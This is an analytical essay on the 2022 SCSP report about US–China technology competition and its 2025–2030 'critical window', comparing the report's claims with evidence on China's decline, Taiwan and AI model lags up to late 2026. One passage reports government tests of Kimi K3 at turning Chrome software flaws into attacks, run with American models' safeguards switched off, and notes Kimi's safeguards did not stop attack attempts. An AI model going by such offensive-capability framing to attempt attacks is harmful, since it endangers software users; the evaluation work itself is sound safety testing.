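# The 2022 SCSP Report "Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness" and Its 2025–2030 Window for US–China AI Competition

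## The report, its authors and the kinds of claim it makes

*Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* is a policy report of nearly 190 pages on the technology contest between the United States and China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private group that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and chaired, released it on 12 September 2022 as its first report. SCSP called the years 2025 to 2030 a "critical window" in which the contest would come to a head. It judged that the United States had a small lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and it listed what the government should do before 2025. By December 2026 almost two years of the window have passed, so readers can compare some of what SCSP wrote with what happened.

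### Origins and method

SCSP is the private continuation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the president, with Schmidt as chair. The 15 members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Their final report, published in March 2021, was about 750 pages long. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) reported the commission's main warning, that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". SCSP's report makes the same kind of conditional claim.

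The commission closed in October 2021, but its team stayed together with Schmidt's backing, as Miller reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021). In its founding announcement of 5 October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) named a board with members from both parties' national security circles. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, had led NSCAI with Schmidt. Michèle Flournoy had been an undersecretary of defense, Nadia Schadlow a deputy national security adviser under President Trump, and Mac Thornberry the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee. Ylli Bajraktari, who had run NSCAI's staff, became chief executive.

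SCSP was modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956. Henry Kissinger gathered well-known thinkers for that project to work out how the United States should respond to a Soviet Union that was catching up in nuclear arms. According to AI Today (2025), a magazine that accompanied SCSP's 2025 expo, Kissinger suggested that Schmidt revive the format for AI and China. Kissinger also wrote the letter that opens the 2022 report.

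The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) was privately funded. Roll Call's *High-tech competition with China should be focus, report urges* identifies the funder as the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and SCSP's own notice, *SCSP Holds First Board of Advisors Meeting* (2021), describes the group as a subsidiary of Schmidt's foundation. Eric Schmidt both chaired and funded SCSP, whereas NSCAI had answered to Congress.

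Between October 2021 and August 2022, SCSP held 4 board meetings and 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts, and its staff had more than 400 "engagements" with people in companies, universities, civil society and government. Six panels covered technology platforms, economy, society, foreign policy, defence and intelligence. In its press release, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022) described the report as the staff's attempt to synthesise what they had heard, not a consensus report. The people listed at the back, including the advisers Condoleezza Rice and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, therefore did not necessarily share any given view in it. The staff also made two slips with figures. They put the cost of 150 planned Chinese reactors at $440 million, where their source says $440 billion, and they gave Virginia's 2021 output as about $492 billion on one page and $591 billion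 on the next, apparently because only the first figure is adjusted for inflation.

"Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness" appeared in September 2022, a month after President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for American chipmaking. In October, the Commerce Department imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips for China, which forbid such sales or require a licence for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so the staff of the Special Competitive Studies Project wrote about AI before most of the public had used a chatbot like it. They had tried the technology themselves, though. For a boxed "ghost chapter", they put questions to three language models (OpenAI's GPT-3, Hugging Face's BLOOM and an early model from Anthropic), generated several answers to each, and printed the ones they thought best. As a caution, they also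 printed the Anthropic model's answer that Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine in 2022, which it gave using training data that stopped in 2021.

### Three battlegrounds and six challenges

SCSP used the word "battleground" for a technology in which it thought the United States must not fall behind. In 2022 it named three battlegrounds, which together make up the hardware, networks and software of a modern economy.

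The first was microelectronics. American companies still led in chip design, but a few firms in East Asia did all the high-end manufacturing, and Taiwan alone produced 92 percent of leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced process available. The second was 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Chinese suppliers, especially Huawei, had been on their way to equipping much of the world while the United States had no product of its own ready to sell. A diplomatic campaign and export controls slowed the Chinese suppliers down. The third was AI. China had adopted a national plan in 2017 to lead the world by 2030, and SCSP complained that the United States got a comparable plan only four years later, from NSCAI.

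SCSP concluded that Washington had noticed all three late and then reacted in a hurry. At the launch-day press call, which the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022) records in full, Bajraktari said the aim was to get the three right "so we're not 5G'd again", which he called the report's bumper sticker. The staff's preliminary judgment was that by 2030, biotechnology, new ways of generating and storing energy, and new forms of manufacturing would join AI, computing and networks as contests the country had to win.

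Against this background the Special Competitive Studies Project set six challenges, one for each panel:

1. Innovation: build a national process by which government, companies and universities pick the technologies that matter and push them forward.
2. Economy: adopt a "techno-industrial strategy", meaning government action to spread advanced technologies, secure their inputs and deny some of them to China.
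3. AI governance: regulate AI sector by sector, mostly through existing agencies, so that the public trusts it and companies can still innovate.
4. Foreign policy: work with other democracies so that third countries have an affordable alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure.
5. Defence: follow a military strategy called Offset-X, with dispersed, networked units and closer teamwork between soldiers and machines.
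6. Intelligence: modernise the spy agencies' technology and have them track foreign economies and technologies as closely as foreign armies.

SCSP attached two dates to this agenda. In a slide deck that shares the title of the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, the United States lays the foundation by 2025 in order to win by 2030, provided it meets the six challenges. The deadline for preparation was therefore 2025, and Bajraktari told reporters that only one budget cycle remained before it. SCSP expected everyone to know the result by 2030 because it thought Chinese military and technological plans would come due in the years between. Missing the 2025 deadline would therefore not yet have meant losing, and an American lead in 2026 does not yet count as a win.

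### What losing would look like

The introduction describes over three pages what could happen if the United States lost the competition with China. In this scenario, China captures the trillions of dollars that new technologies generate, along with most of the jobs. Countries that depend on Chinese networks, including American allies, stop opposing Beijing in a crisis. Other governments copy China's surveillance methods. The open internet splits into national networks, and power grids, ports and banks are vulnerable to Chinese hacking. The American military loses its edge and China annexes Taiwan. Finally, Beijing cuts off rare earth minerals and leading-edge chips, which cripples the US military and causes a depression in the United States.

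The Special Competitive Studies Project introduced its losing scenario as an exercise in imagination, a way of understanding the stakes. It later called such a scenario "plausible", but did not call it likely or give odds. It said that even some of these developments would make for a darker world, but did not state how many would amount to losing.

SCSP gave less space to winning than to losing. On the press call recorded by the Project for Media and National Security, a reporter asked what winning would look like, and Work answered mainly by describing losing. He wanted the United States to control the world's digital infrastructure and dominate its technology platforms, but thought it could do without controlling the production of critical technology. SCSP had no name for the wide range of outcomes between winning and losing, in which neither the United States nor China controls the world's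 infrastructure and both make advanced products.

### How a warning became a prediction

Some of the first news stories presented the report's warning as conditional. Axios' *Losing tech race with China could cost U.S. trillions* (2022) reported that the United States could miss out on trillions of dollars in growth "if it fails to confront" the Chinese challenge. The defence-technology outlet C4ISRNET described a critical moment without predicting the outcome.

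Other coverage was less accurate. The headline of Williams and Tucker's *US Trails China in Key Tech Areas, New Report Warns* fits only half of the article, which also lists the fields in which SCSP put the United States ahead, including AI. In *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*, the columnist David Ignatius wrote that the report's message was that the United States "is losing the race" to develop AI, but SCSP had written that the United States was narrowly ahead and that China was catching up. Further down, Ignatius wrote that the country would lose without a change of policy, and he ended by admitting that it is hard to tell whether America is losing at all. TweakTown's *Former Google CEO drops stark warning about China's coming takeover* is the furthest from the original. According to its opening sentence, SCSP concluded that the United States "will fall second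 to China", and the "if" appears only in the next paragraph.

SCSP contributed to the reporters' interpretation. It described defeat in the present tense ("The PRC annexes Taiwan"), so any line quoted on its own reads like a forecast. SCSP's leaders also spoke more bluntly than their staff wrote. According to the press release, the United States "could lose" without dramatic action, whereas Thornberry told Ignatius, "If we continue on the current path, we lose." Both statements are conditional, but only the press release allows that the United States might stay on its current path and not lose.

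### Four kinds of claim

Much of the confusion clears up once one sorts the statements in the Special Competitive Studies Project's text by what would make them wrong.

Some of the report's claims are judgments about the present, such as the claim that the United States had a small lead in AI in 2022. These were true or false on the day of publication, even if the evidence was thin. SCSP called its rankings "initial assessments" and acknowledged in a footnote that others disagreed.

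A large share of the report's claims are conditional warnings. The staff wrote, for example, that "absent targeted action" the United States was unlikely to close the technology gaps China had opened.

Other claims in the report are goals, not predictions. SCSP proposed that the government call for fusion power on the national grid by 2028. According to SCSP's footnote, the leading fusion companies planned to have full plants running by 2030, so SCSP meant its target to be faster than the industry's own plans. Readers can ask whether the government adopted a goal, whether anyone met it and whether it was sensible, but an unmet goal is not a failed forecast.

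Dated expectations are the rarest kind of claim in the report. The clearest example is the statement that Intel's plans "may potentially allow it to compete" with the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung at the leading edge by 2025. The claim includes a company, a task and a year, but "may potentially" is a double hedge, so no outcome could strictly prove it false.

Nobody can score the report the way forecasting tournaments score their entrants, because claims such as "The United States could lose" give no probability. A tournament question names an event and a deadline, and the forecaster gives a probability. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event never happens, a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.36 and a forecast of 10 percent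 scores 0.01. "Could lose" fits either forecast, so a reader who likes the report can take it as a prudent 10 percent and a critic can take it as an alarmist 60 without either misquoting it.

The condition also makes the warning harder to test. If the United States acts and does not lose, the warning remains untested, and its supporters may even credit it with the good result. If the country does little and still does not lose, that would refute Thornberry's version, but not the press release's, which used only the word "could". Because SCSP never defined how much action counts as "dramatic", people will disagree about which case has occurred.

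Much of the report can still be checked. Readers can compare its 2022 judgments with evidence from that year and with later measurements. Its reasons for expecting a showdown between 2025 and 2030 are mostly claims about Chinese plans, the military balance around Taiwan, population and the pace of technology, and each can be tested separately. Laws, budgets and export rules show whether Washington did what SCSP asked. The dates for the report's few dated expectations have passed or soon will, so readers can judge whether they were right, taking into account how heavily the staff hedged them.

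## Why the report called 2025–2030 the critical window

SCSP explained its choice of years in less than two pages. The Special Competitive Studies Project gave five reasons there, which amount to the following premises:

1. China's military and economic plans must succeed this decade, because its population and economy will weaken afterwards "unless technology provides an escape ramp". China's leaders know this, so they may take more risks before 2030.
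2. The Chinese military is building the capability to invade Taiwan, should the leadership decide to do so this decade. SCSP named no year in the text, but both articles in its footnote have 2027 in the title.
3. In these years companies and countries will establish the dominant platforms in AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and new forms of energy.
4. The European Union, China and others are writing rules for AI while the United States is still debating, so American companies may end up working under foreign rules.
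5. A new presidential term begins in 2025, with one full legislative cycle before it, so the next set of policies has to be ready by then.

The report's case for 2030 as a turning point depends on China's decline, Taiwan and the platforms, since foreign rule-making and the American political calendar were only reasons for Washington to hurry. The sourcing is thin for such a large claim. For China's decline, SCSP cited one study, which it had commissioned from the consultancy Fathom. For the importance of who controls digital infrastructure, it cited an engineering paper on communication delays.

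### Is China running out of time?

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley's *Danger Zone*, published the same summer (2022), made the fullest case for the first premise. It argues that a rising power is most dangerous when its growth slows and its rivals close in, because it may gamble while it still has a chance. Its main examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. The book places China near its peak and considers the 2020s more dangerous than the decades after. SCSP adds that technology might offer China a way out.

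Critics of "peak China" mostly accept that growth is slowing. In *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* (2022), Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors argued that Beijing does not see itself as a declining power and can wait. This is the weak point of the premise, because a government decides whether to gamble based on its own expectations rather than foreign economists' forecasts. SCSP wrote that China's leaders "know the window will close" but gave no source, and one page earlier it wrote that the same leaders claim the future is theirs. They may say one thing in public and believe another, but SCSP offered no evidence of that.

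The evidence for China's decline has held up well. According to China's National Bureau of Statistics, the population has shrunk every year since 2022, and in 2025 it fell by about 3.4 million, to 1.405 billion. Official economic growth was still about 5 percent in 2025. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress in *U.S.-China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025) that China was "perhaps the world's most structurally unbalanced economy". Another chapter of the same annual report, *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, described a "two-speed economy", in which fast growth in favoured high-tech industries had not yet made up for weakness elsewhere.

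Demography is a reason to expect a weaker China over several decades, but it does not explain why the critical window would be 2025–2030. A loss of 3.4 million people is about a quarter of one percent of China's population, and nothing special happens to that trend in 2030. The National Defense University's *Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade* (2025) predicts that Russia will confront its economic and demographic problems first, then China, then the United States, though the choices of national leaders will greatly affect the timing.

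The premise that China is about to weaken is also in tension with the losing scenario in SCSP's introduction, where China dominates the economy of the future. If the premise is right, the United States mainly has to get through the decade without a war. The two ideas are consistent only if China can use the next few years to win a technological position that outlasts its decline, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about platforms.

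### Taiwan and the year 2027

The 2027 date goes back to March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. People in the field call this period the Davidson window. SCSP also cited two sources that were more cautious. In testimony reported in The Jakarta Post's *China unlikely to try seizing Taiwan in next 2 years* (2021), General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, did not dismiss the view that China was speeding up its preparations to be ready around 2027, but he treated readiness and intent as separate questions. Grossman (2021) wrote in *Taiwan is safe until at least 2027, but with one big caveat* that China was not ready to attack. SCSP kept to what these sources supported by describing a capability "should CCP leadership decide" to use it.

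In 2023, CIA director William Burns said that Xi Jinping had told the military to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully. Two later American assessments are compatible because one concerns China's capability and the other its intent. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's annual report, which said that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026, the intelligence agencies wrote that China's leaders do not plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agencies also said Chinese officials see an invasion as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure.

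By October 2026, US officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous officials, gives two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has set back military readiness and left only two active members, one of them Xi, on a Central Military Commission that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row, the officials think China may lean more toward using force.

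The Washington Times (2026) complained that the intelligence agencies had minimised the threat. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to measures that are hard to explain except as preparation for an invasion: civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing troops without a port, and dozens of hardened air bases. On 5 December 2026 the US commander in the Pacific, Admiral Sam Paparo, said that China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months. According to Altman (2026), in *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, Paparo avoids treating 2027 as a "go by date" and worries more about Beijing's growing confidence.

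The premise is therefore true as SCSP worded it, but it gives the window a beginning and no end, because a force growing this quickly will be more dangerous in 2032 than in 2028. According to the officials, an election result would make 2028 risky, but SCSP did not mention this in its argument for the window. 2028 may be the next example of a pattern criticized in Ketagalan Media's *Why 2027 Is a Marker, Not a Deadline* (2026), in which a new feared date takes over the discussion of Taiwan every few years.

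### Does an early lead last?

SCSP did not explain why the winners of these years should keep their position, but the usual reason is lock-in. Once developers, suppliers and customers have settled on one system, they would each lose something by leaving it, and every new user makes it more attractive to the next. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission applies this reasoning to China in *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, which says that being first in fields such as synthetic biology, quantum technology and humanoid robots would let China set the rules for later entrants. China can also carry out long-term plans. The Commission's *Made in China 2025* found that the country had met or exceeded many of the targets it set in 2015 for market share, local sourcing and technology.

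The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the main opposing case. He studies general purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over time and change many other industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he explains that a country gains power from such a technology by spreading it through the whole economy, because nearly every sector has potential users. That spread depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. In Ding's history of the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and mechanical skills more widely.

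If Ding is right, people who count inventions will overrate some countries. In his Senate statement, Ding (2023) defined a "diffusion deficit" as a strong capacity to innovate combined with a weak capacity to spread inventions, and said analysts misjudged the postwar Soviet Union because it had one. He thinks China has the same problem. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), he told the Commission that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" by this measure. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he cited China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies as evidence.

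Ding's thesis counts against the idea of a critical window, because countries take decades to spread a general purpose technology, and an early five-year lead may not decide much. One objection is that his cases mostly involve machines, which factories had to buy and install, while an AI model can reach millions of users in weeks. China's slow adoption of older software is also only indirect evidence about AI. But a company with access to a model still has to change how it works, so I expect fast access to shorten the process Ding describes without removing it.

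SCSP partly agreed with Ding. It cited his work in its chapter on the economy to argue for a better-trained workforce, and it made "Encourage Technology Diffusion" one of the two objectives of its techno-industrial strategy. Even the sentence about platforms refers to countries that "establish, adopt, and scale" them. But SCSP never estimated how long adoption takes, which could have helped justify the dates.

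SCSP's own account of 5G also counts against strict lock-in, since it suggests that others can reverse an early lead, though doing so is expensive. In that account, Washington slowed the Chinese suppliers down, and nobody had yet won the race to develop 5G applications. But American operators had to rip out and replace equipment they had already installed, and SCSP asked for more money and stricter deadlines for the work.

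AI abilities also become cheap unusually quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some prices have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question; less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. A country that cannot afford this year's best AI can therefore often afford the same ability soon afterwards, which makes it hard to keep any particular ability exclusive. Falling prices do less to counter lock-in through customers and standards, and they do not help a country that needs the newest ability now, for instance to find weaknesses in its own software before an attacker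 does.

### What would have to be true after 2030

However important the events in it, the window would be critical only if the positions countries hold in 2030 lasted, so that a country behind then could not catch up later at a bearable cost. Policy before 2030 would also have to make a difference that the same policy in, say, 2033 could not. A new chip factory might pass this test if customers sign up for decades with whoever builds first, but not if a latecomer can spend the money a few years later and get the same factory.

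The premise about China's decline supports a window ending in 2030 only if the danger of a Chinese gamble shrinks after that year. If China is as willing to take risks in 2035 as in 2028, and better armed, the years to 2030 will have been only the start of a long rivalry. A war over Taiwan could by itself make the window critical, because so much of the world's chip production is there, but it would be weak evidence about whether SCSP was right about platforms.

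### From China's deadline to a race for powerful AI

SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness*, published in May 2024, again says that success between 2025 and 2030 is critical. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and the main reason for urgency had become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. SCSP wrote in the introduction that other nations would "undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve it". China's troubles now played a smaller part in the argument. SCSP thought they might have permanently delayed China's rise to the world's largest economy, but could also make it more aggressive abroad.

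The 2022 report described a "window of opportunity" for China. Two years later, in a chapter on the economy, SCSP used the same phrase for an American chance to turn a lead in software and AI into "durable advantages" in robotics, biotechnology, manufacturing and nuclear energy. The subtitle made the same shift, from challenges to "Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory".

Bajraktari confirmed at a CFR event that SCSP had modelled the *Vision* on NSC-68, the 1950 paper in which Paul Nitze and other officials called for a large American build-up against the Soviet Union. The choice is revealing because NSC-68 also had a critical date, 1954, by which it expected the Soviet Union to have enough atomic bombs for a devastating surprise attack. No such attack came that year, which neither proved nor refuted the warning.

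Others shared SCSP's new emphasis. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the *Vision* with *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a month later. The post concludes that mainstream Washington discussion was already moving in a similar direction. In its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025), SCSP also reassessed the twelve technologies it had expected in 2022 to drive the competition from 2025 to 2030.

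Schmidt's own statements support more than one view. At an SCSP event in April 2025, he described what he called the San Francisco consensus, the belief that AGI would arrive within three to five years and that AI would be improving itself. In March, he had argued with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) against a crash programme to reach AGI first, because rivals who feared American dominance would probably sabotage it. In August, he and Selina Xu took a position close to Ding's, writing in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI and that the United States could fall behind China, which was busy using the AI it already had.

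The argument that a short lead could be decisive depends on AI speeding up AI research. At a steady pace, a country six months behind another lacks half a year of progress. If AI takes over AI research and makes it ten times faster, those same six months contain what used to be five years of progress, and the leader may be able to do things the follower can't defend against. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

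If these forecasts are right, the years to 2030 could be critical for a reason that SCSP did not give in 2022. For an early lead to decide the competition, the research speed-up would have to be large despite the time and chips that experiments need, and the follower would have to fail to steal or copy the leading model. The leader would also have to turn its advantage into power before the follower's own research sped up, which depends partly on Ding's question of how fast institutions can use what laboratories invent. These conditions could all be met, but they make the claim narrower than "whoever is ahead in 2030 wins".

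### Objections to the race itself

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can help start one, and that people who think they are racing have reason to neglect safety and avoid cooperation. Chinese writers use similar language. A commentary in China Daily in March 2026 called the next five years "a key window for China to consolidate its strategic initiative" and predicted that the United States would try harder to hold China back. Each side can cite the other's statements as evidence that it must hurry.

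Critics also doubt that the threat was ever as close as the window metaphor suggests. In EIG's 2024 podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding said the idea that China was poised to overtake the United States in AI was an illusion, and described China as a "fast follower". Warnings of a closing window also keep recurring. In June 2026, the Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* again warned that the window for change was narrowing.

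SCSP's defenders can fairly answer that it did not create the rivalry. China had its own AI plan in 2017, and its latest five-year plan, as Skinner notes, aims for greater self-reliance in science and technology by 2030. If only one side stops competing, the other may develop the technology first. This argument is strongest for ordinary technologies, where the runner-up loses money and influence. It is weaker for AI that improves itself, because a country could develop it first and still lose control of it. SCSP's 2022 summary of its priorities for governing AI covered privacy, facial recognition, bias and disinformation, but not the risk of losing control.

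## Who led in AI and other technologies in 2022, and who leads now

The case for a critical window assumes that someone can tell who is ahead. In 2022, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) assessed which country led in nine technologies. It judged that China led in 5G, commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium battery production. It thought the United States had "modest leads" in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space technology and cloud computing, but warned that China could overtake it in these. In AI, it thought the United States had "a small lead with China catching up quickly across the AI stack". The stack, a scheme SCSP adopted from NSCAI, consists of talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration.

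The ranking takes up three sentences, and SCSP gave no scores to support it. It also did not define what counts as a lead. That matters most for AI, because the common ways of measuring a lead give different results.

### What a lead in AI can mean

One measure of the AI lead is how long the trailing country's best models take to match the leader's. Epoch AI calculates this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its comparison, which includes models up to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. SCSP therefore named the right leader, but whether the lead was small depends on whether seven months is considered a small gap.

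In Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in their October 2025 comparison. This lag is only a rough measure of the gap between the US and China. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but Chinese companies also sell closed models and American companies also publish weights.

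Journalists more often report gaps in scores. Citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the top American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Such percentages depend on the test, so the difference between 2.7 and 6 percent should not be read as a change over time.

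Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ widely in practice. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026), which relied mainly on user reports and less on benchmarks, found Chinese models close to Western ones on short tasks and on conversation in Chinese. On tasks that take hours, such as changing a program across many files, the Chinese models lost track of information or made mistakes more often. The article estimated that they would need another one to two years to catch up on these longer tasks.

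The American lead looks much bigger in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, released that September. The first figure is about 33 times the second, though Epoch marks both as speculative. On the capabilities index, the two models are only about two points apart, at 147.4 and 145.3. An American lead in hardware does not produce an equally large lead in models, at least when the other side uses computing power efficiently.

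According to Caixin Global, China led in research publications, with 41 percent of top papers, while American organisations produced 50 notable models in the AI Index, compared with 30 from China. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion. Papers and investment are inputs, and the same amount of either does not always produce the same results in either country.

Which country leads in adoption depends on the kind of user. Chinese open models accounted for about 41 percent of worldwide downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, over the past year, according to Hugging Face figures reported by Huxiu. ChatGPT was still far ahead among consumers outside China. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve millions of people.

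### One model, two lags

Two careful measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, gave very different results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, published on yaroslavvb's personal website, put it 2.2 months behind.

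Each figure is the gap between two release dates. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, Digital Today reported. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, eight months before V4 Pro. The other calculation uses the earliest closed model with the same score as V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. The figures differ only because V4 Pro is matched to a different American model in each, and the match depends on which tasks go into the average.

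The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a result similar to CAISI's on hacking skills. This second source is useful because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a sceptic might suspect it of wanting a large gap. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which would put it five to eight months behind. AISI found leading open models four to seven months behind on these skills in general, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

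The longer lag is probably more relevant to national security, because it is based on tests that are closer to what governments worry about. The shorter lag may matter more to a company that wants a cheap model for ordinary office work.

### From DeepSeek's shock to Kimi

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The release wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Investors had assumed that only companies with enormous budgets could build such a model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier.

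R1 still trailed OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scoring 139.3 on Epoch's index to o1's 142.7. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals roughly three months of progress. R1's low price was most of the surprise, but that advantage is disputed. In the 2025 evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in cost as well as in performance, security and adoption.

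Since then DeepSeek has become one of several strong Chinese developers. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It also saw a growing number of Chinese companies near the same level. Gul contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The lag doesn't measure this kind of strength because it compares only the best model from each country.

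Moonshot released its next big model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and it drew contradictory assessments within a single week, as V4 Pro had. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible part of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

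The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. It scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the best models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

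The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, while Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an attacker without special access, the gap in usable hacking ability may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) ranks it fourth overall. At launch it trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 each. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever come so close to the frontier. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the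 Chinese developers the model overtook.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did less well with real users. 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) that it ranked first among open-weight models but only 13th among all models on Agent Arena, which bases its ranking on more than 17,500 long working sessions.

The latest signs point to a wider gap. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Intelligence Index, although it gave Kimi a lower score (46 to 47) than Artificial Analysis does. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, partly because of export controls. On balance, the United States still leads in the most capable models, by a few months to most of a year, and China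 leads in open-weight ones. SCSP's "small lead" would still be a fair description, but "catching up quickly" fits some months of the past four years much better than others.

### The other eight technologies

The lead in technologies such as batteries and rockets changes more slowly than the lead in AI models. The evidence below runs to the end of 2025, so the leaders may have changed since then.

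| Technology | 2022 judgment | Best evidence | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
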